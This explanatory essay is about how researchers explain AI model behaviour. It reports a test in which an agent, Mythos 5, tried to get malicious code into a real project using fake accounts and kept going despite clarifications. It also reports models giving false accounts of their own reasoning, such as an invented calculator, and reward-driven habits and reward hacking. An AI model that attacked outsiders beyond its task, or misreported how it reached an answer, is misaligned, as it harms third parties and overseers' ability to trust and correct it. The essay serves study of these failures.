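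The draws matter more in longer outputs, because one early draw can change the direction of the whole response. This is especially true of agents, which are models that carry out a task, sometimes for days, by issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next.

### An agent that acted against a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several of them could carry out cyberattacks. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to do this by permitted means. It then tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for its acceptance. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attempt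 caused no real-world harm.

Some counterfactuals about this episode can be answered without reruns. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. Without that access, the agent could not have reached the project. The access explains how a test came to affect a real person, but not why the model tried to reach the project.

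Mythos 5 may have acted as it did because it took the people it was targeting for simulated characters in the exercise, since it called them "personas" in the transcript. If it acted for lack of information, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by changing the text the model continued from.

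Agents on long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically has the model summarise its work and continue with the summary as its prompt. Järviniemi and colleagues produced such a summary of the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added as many as 16 clarifications to it, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the agent was on the live internet. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. It had no internet access, and a second model made up realistic results for its commands. The researchers did 25 runs for each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, or 225 in all. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

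After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone real, but even with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25.

At least in the replays, then, missing information about the maintainer did not explain why the agent kept going. A clear prohibition would probably have stopped it, much as treating syphilis would have prevented paresis, but here it is less clear which part of the added section would have made the difference. Besides the prohibition, that section repeated that the maintainers were real and outside the test, and told the model to undo what it had already done to them. Most of the information was already in the 16 clarifications, so the prohibition and the instruction to undo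 the actions are the likelier cause, but the runs cannot separate them.

The clarifications were also added in random sets rather than one at a time, so the average of about four does not show which ones changed the model's answers to the direct questions. The grouping hardly matters for the model's behavior, which did not change even with the full set.

Other features of the design limit what the figures mean. "Continuing" covered preparations for an attack as well as attempts, so the 25 out of 25 may include runs in which the model only prepared. The sample is also small. If the true rate were 89 percent, all 25 runs would still continue about one time in twenty. In all their experiments, the researchers reworded the summary before adding any clarifications, for example by changing "personas" to "people", so no replay measures the effect of the original wording. The replays show only that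 the model did not need that wording to continue.

### From 25 replays back to one run

Järviniemi and colleagues could not hold the original random draws fixed, so their replays follow the simple semantics, in which the model gets a changed prompt and new draws. This choice made a large difference for the colours, but it makes almost none here. If an agent continues on nearly every run from a given summary, we learn almost nothing about the draws on one particular run from the fact that it continued. Keeping or replacing those draws therefore leads to nearly the same answer, and either method would put the chance of continuing despite the prohibition at about 12 percent. The two methods give clearly different answers only when the actual outcome was far from certain.

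According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of its 43 runs. The replays don't show why this run went wrong when 34 others did not. Every replay starts after the agent had chosen the maintainer as a target and made a first approach, and each keeps the summary's ranked list of next steps against the project. The replays therefore show why the agent continued once it had started. To find out why it started, researchers would have to restart the run from earlier and earlier points and see where the rate of attacks begins to climb. Comparing the 43 runs would not be enough to explain this, because they did not all use the same prompt. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that the test used two simulated networks, and that some runs had faulty instructions which put the intended route to the data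 off limits.

The researchers also gave the same summaries to other models, which is a crude way of changing the weights. Across ten models, 42 percent of the runs continued the attack, and Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic, never did. In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and Opus 5.5 in none. So the incident was not a fluke of sampling, and the outcome depended heavily on which model was running.

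It is harder to say what about the model made the difference. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have improved the newer models, while the institute cannot rule out that they behaved well because they recognised a test. In the invented scenarios, Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned a possible test of its alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Anthropic models mentioned this possibility much more often. Switching models changes both how the model tends to behave and how often it identifies a possible test, so the comparison cannot show which change lowered the rate.

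The replays also cast doubt on the idea that the agent attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 after every turn whether the maintainer was real. The longer the attack had gone on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. The results of its commands did not support this. Another model reviewed them and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs, were neutral in 6 and favoured a link in 1.

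The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that allow a task to go ahead, though they describe their evidence as relatively indirect. If they are right, the stated belief may be like the barometer, because the model's tendency to finish the task may have produced both the belief and the attack. Editing the summary can't settle this, because an edit may affect the model's behavior by many routes. Someone would have to change whatever inside the model corresponds to the belief, leave the text alone, and see whether the attack stopped.

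## A sum answered correctly, and the model's false account of how

Researchers at Anthropic have made this kind of change inside a model, for a task much simpler than a cyberattack. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Children learn this method at school, but when the researchers looked inside the model, they found that it had used a different one.

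### Two routes to 95

The model estimated the sum's size and, in parallel, calculated its last digit. For the estimate, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 fed into a feature for adding two such numbers, which fed into a feature for sums near 92. For the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 fed into a feature for adding such a pair, which fed into a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

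The model's account was partly right. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, so in a sense the model did add the ones. But carrying makes the tens depend on the ones, and the model's estimate hardly depended on the last digits. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) suppressed the features for those digits in the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, and found that the feature for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact.

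Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1. It learned to do sums because training strengthened whatever weights produced the right totals, and nothing required the resulting method to match the explanations. The false account therefore has causes, but they don't include the calculation it describes, which never took place.

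An arithmetic test would not have shown that the model's explanation was false, because the answer was correct, as it would have been if the model had really carried the 1. Grading the explanation would not have shown this either, because the method it describes is correct.

### Building an explanation from the inside

A network like Haiku is hard to read directly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a block of units called a multilayer perceptron, which processes the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of these blocks using features instead of the original units, with a penalty for using many features at once. Keeping few features active makes them easier to label, because a person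 can look up the texts in which each one is active. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on average at a given token.

The researchers build a replacement model by putting the features in place of the blocks. This model makes errors, so for each prompt they add back the difference between its activity and Haiku's, and they copy Haiku's attention. These corrections guarantee that the model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

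With attention fixed, the input to any feature t is a simple sum over the earlier items s that feed into it:

input to t = Σ (activity of s × strength of the connection from s to t).

For example, if the feature for numbers ending in 6 had an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 0.5, it would contribute 1. The researchers start from the output "95" and trace the contributions back to the prompt. The resulting map, called an attribution graph, can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes the parts with little influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the parts and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour that the full graph explains. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

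The same formula helps to explain why the model needs something like an addition table. A single feature that received separate contributions from the two numbers could not be active only when they add up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both inputs would have to exceed its threshold. But the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 together contain the same four contributions, so at least one of them would also exceed the threshold, and the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step. This explanation is mathematical, like Lange's account of regression to the mean, and it applies however the training went. It explains why the model has features for particular pairs of digits, but not why it answered 95.

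An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers change some of Haiku's features and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts, which is the sort of test Woodward's approach calls for. When they reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have led to 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Neither answer shows whether the model carries, since 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 would also carry a 1. The evidence against carrying is that the size estimate stayed the same.

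A stronger test came from text with no plus sign. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959. The model correctly predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected from a label based only on arithmetic problems.

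### How often the method works

The sum is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because they published the cases that worked, the examples make the method look more reliable than it is.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the fit on a smaller model with 18 layers. Without the corrections for individual prompts, the replacement model's most probable token matched the original's about 50 percent of the time. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. They also switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the influences shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would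 mean that the graphs put all the effects in the right order of size. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later.

Copying the original model's attention leaves another gap. When the researchers asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered B. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, which is what most people would want explained.

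A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread fills some of this gap by measuring how much each attention head, a component that controls where information moves, contributes to the connections in a graph. This confirmed some hypotheses that the 2025 study could not test, though the researchers say that many questions about attention remain open. Other groups have rebuilt the circuit-tracing method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, describes a public library for tracing circuits in models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, which are far smaller than the leading systems. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents early work on using features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which features will alter a model's behaviour. The team asks readers to treat such results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. None of this work provides a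 routine way to explain an arbitrary answer.

When the method does work, it can answer questions a doctor might ask about a diagnostic model. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about, and Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although its name was not in the prompt. The pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure and then the other findings. When the researchers suppressed the features, the most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This was a single textbook case, and the researchers say it does not justify relying on a model's medical answers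 without human experts.

### Explanations that models write themselves

Most users can't trace features, but they can ask the model for its reasoning, and sometimes the reasoning it writes is faithful. When Haiku found the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the graph, which showed it working out the square root of 64. They did not match when a problem called for the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly. In one version, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. In another, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8.

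Changing the prompt is enough to distinguish the square root case from the cosine case. When Lindsey and colleagues varied the answer that the user suggested, the model's steps for the cosine consistently led to the suggested answer, but it always found that the square root of 64 was 8. If the suggestion for the cosine happened to be right, the model's answer would be right too, and a success rate would count it as correct. The graphs don't show why the model used the suggestion, because this depends on attention.

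In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested self-explanations on a larger scale, using six sets of tasks and seven models of 7 to 70 billion weights. After each model answered a question, the researchers asked it to revise the question so that its answer would change to a particular target. They then gave the model the revised question in a fresh conversation and checked whether its answer matched the target. For school maths problems, the target was the original answer plus a random number from 1 to 10.

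A Llama model correctly answered 16 pounds to one problem about the weight of a box of sweets. The researchers asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the first 2 pounds of jelly beans to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem afresh, the model answered 26.

The table shows how often each model hit the target at a temperature of 0. For the last column, the prompt with the revised question also included the earlier conversation.

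| Model (billions of weights) | Film reviews, fresh conversation | Maths, fresh conversation | Maths, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (8) | 42% | 4% | 17% |
| Llama (70) | 94% | 13% | 61% |
| Mistral (7) | 84% | 6% | 52% |
| Mistral (24) | 98% | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma (9) | 98% | 2% | 21% |
| Gemma (27) | 99% | 6% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32) | 92% | 3% | 54% |

Poor arithmetic could account for much of the models' failure on the maths problems, so the figures are weaker evidence than they seem that the models could not predict their own behaviour. In the sweets example, the model failed to write a problem with the answer 25, then answered its own problem incorrectly. The researchers had asked for answers without written working. Models in 2026 are far better at mathematics, so the single-digit figures are poor evidence about them.

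The high figures for film reviews are not good evidence of self-knowledge either. A person can turn a negative review into a positive one without knowing how a particular model reads reviews. In the revisions that hit the target, each model's average edit was also between 42 and 80 percent of the review's length, and edits that large do not show which parts of the review mattered.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tried to get smaller edits by asking the models to name the parts of the question that had led to the answer and then change only those. The effect was inconsistent. The larger Mistral model's success in maths rose from 0 to over 70 percent, while the larger Llama model's success on yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, fell from 90 to 47 percent.

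The earlier conversation contains the target, so a model can hit it by repeating the number. This accounts for the jump in the table's last column more simply than self-knowledge does. For this reason, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), another study of explanations of this kind, treats a fresh conversation as essential to the test.

A model may predict its own behaviour correctly without looking inward, because it has read a great deal about language models and could work out what a system like itself would probably do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers have tried to rule this out. Binder and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. If it does, it has some access to itself that an observer lacks. Separately,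 an Anthropic researcher altered a model's internal state and tested whether the model could report the change. Lederman and Mahowald argued in 2026 that the results show only that a model can detect a change, not that it has direct access to what changed. Someone asking a model how it reached 95 needs it to have direct access of this kind.

### Is a mechanism the right level of explanation?

Researchers who agree that an explanation should cite causes still disagree about how much detail to look for. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that explaining outputs one at a time is not enough. They want to understand how a system's parts work together, as biologists do with organisms, because this helps predict the system's behavior in new situations.

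Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. They say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this, and that pointing out that the label mattered does not explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers then found units inside CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain. A tester could also have discovered the problem by photographing labelled fruit, but only after thinking to try it, and would still have had to explain the lower success rate on those pictures.

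In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the search for mechanisms will probably fail. They compare large models to the weather, another complex system, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything, including the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

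Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the poor record of past attempts to explain models. A 2020 study found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the units behind one task in a model with 70 billion weights, and the explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a method for finding features in a model, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns of activity spread across many units, which researchers can identify, amplify or suppress without knowing how each unit contributes.

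Kästner and Crook had already replied to the worry about size. Nobody has to examine every weight, because the same patterns recur throughout a network and a fairly abstract description is often enough. They cite a group of curve-detecting units in an image classifier. The group involves more than 50,000 weights, but Chris Olah and colleagues described its method in a few sentences and then built a version by hand that responded to images in much the same way.

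A single output is also easier to explain than a whole model, because few features are active at any one token. This only partly answers the objection, since even a pruned graph often has hundreds of items and tens of thousands of connections, and the two-route account of 36 + 59 is a further simplification made by hand. The unexpected 91 may be a small instance of the loss that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe. The labels "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" were good enough to explain the original answer, but not to predict every result of changing the features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of the definition of the field, and the 91 at least shows that predictions based on such labels can fail.

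The objection about the poor record is harder to answer. The addition study came out two months before the essay, and its successful interventions count against the claim that the returns have been close to zero. But the study relies on the same idea as sparse autoencoders, that a small number of readable features can stand in for the network's activity. It also gave no satisfying account of about three quarters of the prompts.

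Williams and colleagues deny that mechanistic research must reduce everything to the smallest parts. A neuron firing is part of a mechanism in the brain, and the ion channels that make it fire are a mechanism too. They argue that neither level is the only real one and that researchers should choose the level that suits their purpose. On this view, the patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott want to study are also parts of a mechanism, at a higher level. Karimi similarly says that mechanistic interpretability succeeds at discovering causes, but that people cannot follow it across billions of small components unless researchers group them into larger ones.

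This reply narrows the disagreement but does not affect the strong claim. Suppressing a pattern spread over thousands of units and watching the behaviour change is as much a test of a cause as suppressing one feature. The two sides still dispute whether the larger patterns are enough for safety, and whether the money spent on finding smaller ones would do more good elsewhere.

The right level of explanation can also depend on which alternative answer someone has in mind. The route that determined the last digit explains why Haiku answered 95 rather than 94, while the estimate of the sum's size explains why it answered 95 rather than 85. A list of every multiplication in the network would contain both explanations, but nobody could find them in it.

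## The word "goblin", traced to rewards in training

Tracing features shows how a network's weights produced an answer, but not why the network has those weights. That explanation has to come from the model's training. In April 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a training-based explanation of why its models kept mentioning goblins.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs. One response is not enough to identify a tic, since a single use of "goblin" might be an apt joke, so OpenAI had to start with the word's frequency.

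### How OpenAI found the reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, when users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

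A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned such creatures even more often. ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt instructing the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin".

The company suspected its reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Investigators compared training responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other responses to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because, in 76.2 percent of the datasets they examined, it gave higher scores to the responses that mentioned the creatures.

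That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also turned up without it. During training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training, and suggested that later training could have helped it spread. Developers reuse some of a model's responses as examples for further training, so a word rewarded in one setting can end up in examples for every setting. The examples for GPT-5.5 did contain many goblins and gremlins, and further checks found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics too.

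OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Goblins became more common again in that model, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, developers added an instruction to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids the model to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

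### Correlations and interventions

The 175 percent rise is correlated with the launch of a new model, but this doesn't establish that the model caused it. Users may also have started asking for different things after the launch. If OpenAI counted all mentions rather than mentions per response, any growth in traffic would have added to the rise.

The Nerdy figures are also a correlation, though a very strong one. Nerdy responses had 66.7 / 2.5, or about 26.7, times the average number of goblins per response, and the rest had 33.3 / 97.5, or about 0.34 times the average, so goblins were about 78 times as common with the personality as without it. But this is an ordinary conditional frequency, like the one for portable X-ray machines, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI argues that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly,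 which counts against fashion as the explanation but not against a difference in what users ask. The figure of 78 also doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the reward, because a prompt that asks for playful language might bring out goblins even in a model that never received the reward.

The comparison of scores was better controlled, because both groups of responses were answers to the same task. Still, the responses with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the grader may have been scoring that playfulness. Investigators could test this by replacing only the word "goblin" with "bug" in a response and scoring it again. OpenAI doesn't report such a test. The 76.2 percent also counts datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the advantage.

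Withdrawing the personality was a real intervention, but it changed the model's prompts and did not change its weights. Removing the reward changed the training, but OpenAI also filtered the data, and its account gives no goblin rate for a model trained after both changes.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, came closer to the experiment that OpenAI's account lacks. They collected thousands of responses that mention goblins and trained small open models to imitate them. They kept the examples the same and varied the system prompt used in training, so any difference in how far the habit spread must come from that prompt or from chance. In one experiment, they trained a model with a persona (a system prompt describing a character), with no system prompt, or with no system prompt first and then a persona. The table shows how often its responses mentioned goblins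 afterwards.

| Goblin training | With that persona | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a persona alone barely affected the model's responses under other prompts. After the earlier training without a system prompt, the same persona training raised the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 percent. To explain this, Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona which influences all the others, so a change to the default spreads while a change to a distant persona stays local. They also trained a model under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", after which it mentioned goblins in 39.4 percent of responses under other prompts. When they penalised the model during training for changing its answers to questions without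 a system prompt, that figure fell to 4.5 percent.

These results suggest that the effects of Nerdy training would not necessarily have spread on their own, which makes the reuse of goblin-filled responses more important to OpenAI's account. But Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit with examples rather than rewards, and their models were far smaller than ChatGPT's. In a separate experiment where they did use rewards, a way of cheating on coding tests spread easily to other prompts. The goblin habit may therefore still have spread directly from the Nerdy reward.

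### The prompt as trigger, the training as structure

The word "goblin" came back in GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had removed one kind of cause but not yet the other. Dretske (2004) calls these triggering and structuring causes in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*. A triggering cause comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause is whatever made the trigger have that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

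When the word "goblin" appears in a Nerdy response, the user's question and the system prompt are the trigger. The rewards in training are a structuring cause, because they helped make that prompt lead to goblins. A user who wants fewer goblins today needs to know about the prompt, while an engineer building the next model needs to know about the rewards.

*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes a common objection to Dretske's use of this distinction for human behaviour: it explains why a type of mental state leads to a type of movement, but not what the state contributes on each occasion. Similarly, the reward explains why the Nerdy prompt tends to produce goblins, but someone may want to know why a particular response mentioned one. A follower of Lewis can answer that the reward helped to shape the weights that produced this response, so it belongs to the response's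 causal history. That makes the reward relevant, but doesn't establish how much difference it made on this occasion.

### Past reward is a cause, and a success rate is not

"The model outputs 'goblin' because responses that mentioned goblins scored well in training" sounds much like "the model outputs 'Canberra' because it is usually right about capitals". Both explanations cite past success, but only the first cites a cause, because the scores changed the model's weights.

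In one common method of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. Suppose two responses that mention goblins score 8 and two that don't score 6. The average is 7, so the algorithm makes the first two more probable and the others less probable. It adjusts the probability of every token in a response, whether or not that token affected the score. A grader that favours playfulness can therefore reinforce a particular word.

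Suppose the developers had recorded the same scores but never used them to adjust the weights. The model would not have acquired the habit from them. So the average score alone does not explain the habit. The explanation is that particular scores led to changes in the weights at particular moments in training. A success rate measured today cannot have shaped the weights that produced today's answer.

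*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models with graders that had known biases, including a bias towards certain wording. After a certain point in training, the biased grader's score kept rising while an unbiased score levelled off or fell. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's that a grader's bias towards certain wording can change a model's behaviour, because the researchers chose the bias in advance.

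Two other biases in the study had no such effect. The researchers suspect that the model produced the favoured behaviour too rarely to have much chance of being rewarded for it. A reward can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. The Nerdy reward therefore explains why the model used "goblin" more often, but not why it used the word in the first place. Presumably the model had learned the word from its pretraining text and first used it because it was prompted to use playful language.

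### From many goblins to one

Suppose the whole 175 percent rise was an increase per response and was due to the change in training. For every 100 responses with a goblin before the launch, there would be 275 afterwards, and 175 of those, or about 64 percent, would be excess. That share alone does not show that training caused any given goblin with a probability of 64 percent.

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, show why this does not follow. They imagine 24 former soldiers who develop leukaemia within 20 years of exposure to radiation from a nuclear test. Without the radiation, there would have been 18 cases, so the excess share is 6 / 24, or 25 percent. Greenland and Robins then give two biological stories that fit these numbers:

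- The radiation caused mutations in six soldiers, who would not otherwise have become ill, and did nothing to the rest. It contributed to 25 percent of the cases.
- The radiation brought every case forward by five years. Six soldiers who would have become ill after the 20 years became ill within them, and the other 18 became ill sooner than they would have. It contributed to 100 percent of the cases.

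Both stories predict the same totals, so only knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia, not more cases, would help to decide between them.

The goblin counts fit the same two explanations. Perhaps training added a goblin to 175 responses and had no influence on the other 100, which might be answers about fantasy novels. Training then contributed to 64 percent of the 275 responses. Or perhaps training made the model mention goblins sooner in every response. Without that training, 175 responses would have ended before any goblin appeared, and in the other 100 the goblin would have appeared in the fifth paragraph instead of the first. Training then contributed to all 275.

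*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to confuse the excess share with the probability that an exposure contributed to one person's illness. The excess share can still serve as a lower bound on that probability. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking and lung cancer, explains how a court could use this bound. If exposure more than doubles the risk, it probably contributed to a given case, provided that nothing sets that case apart from the rest. Under the assumptions above, training probably contributed to a given use of "goblin", because the word became 2.75 times as common. "Gremlin" became only 1.52 times as common, which gives an excess share of 34 percent. Since this is only a minimum, the probability that training contributed to a given use of "gremlin" could still be above one half.

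The 64 percent figure is an average over different kinds of output. A goblin in a tax calculation is more likely to come from the training change than one in the plot of a fantasy game. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about scientific writing. Researchers estimated from changes in vocabulary that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, but we can't tell from that estimate how a particular abstract was written.

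Someone with access to both sets of weights can narrow the class to a single prompt. Suppose a tax question leads to a goblin in 30 of 1,000 runs with the new weights and in 3 of 1,000 with the old ones. The excess share is then 27 / 30, or 90 percent. That is much better evidence about this goblin than the average, but it is still a share of many runs. It also includes the effect of everything that changed between the two models, and the Nerdy reward may be only part of that.

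### Linking an output to particular training examples

Researchers use training-data attribution to find which training examples were responsible for a model's output. The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the output becomes less probable. Retraining a large model once for every example is impractical, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions.

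An influence function compares two gradients. A gradient lists how much the loss on a text would change with each weight. If the gradients for a training example z and an output z′ point in similar directions, then training on z also made z′ more probable. The estimate is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is a gradient of the loss and H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. A high score means that removing z should make z′ less probable.

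A toy model with two weights shows why H matters. Let the output's gradient be (2, 1), and let two training examples have gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 2). Ignoring H, we score each example by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, which gives 6 for the first and 0 for the second. If the loss curves four times as sharply for the first weight as for the second, the first product must be divided by 4, and both examples score 1.5. For a model with 100 million weights, H has ten quadrillion entries, so all practical methods approximate it, and different approximations can rank the examples differently.

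Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations on small models. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, from the training data and trained a second model on the rest. If only the original model learned the property, the removed sentences were roughly the ones responsible. The researchers then checked how many of the ten sentences each approximation scored highest were among those removed.

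On average, the methods favoured the right sentences, but the results varied widely. For patterns such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences were right. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best method reached only 30 percent, while a simple keyword search reached 100 percent. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the best result was 35 percent. In a model trained on Wikipedia, one of the better methods mostly picked sentences that mentioned only one of the two names. Such sentences may still have influenced the answer, since a model may guess a name partly because it has seen it often, but they don't show where the model learned the fact.

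Tracing a habit to a single training example is difficult partly because many examples can cause it together. If a thousand examples containing goblins caused the habit, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Sindlinger and colleagues note that removing one example at a time tends to miss such group effects, and that chance differences between training runs can outweigh the effect of a single example. They used only one random seed and no model close to the size of ChatGPT's. It is uncertain how well tracing would work on larger models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites others in which the scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data.

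Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start instead from the generated text. They train the model slightly towards it and slightly away from it, and see which training examples' losses change most. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence, and their method can look for sources of style as well as facts, which is necessary for tracing a verbal tic. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that, with several methods available, someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their claim about where an output came from.

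Even a perfect method of this kind might not have led OpenAI to the Nerdy reward, because it searches for texts and the reward was a score. If applied to a GPT-5.5 response that mentioned a goblin, it might have pointed to the goblin-filled responses among the model's training examples. Those responses helped cause the habit, but they had themselves resulted from the reward, and investigators would still have had to ask why an earlier model wrote them.

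## Good answers given for the wrong reason: a test for serving the grader

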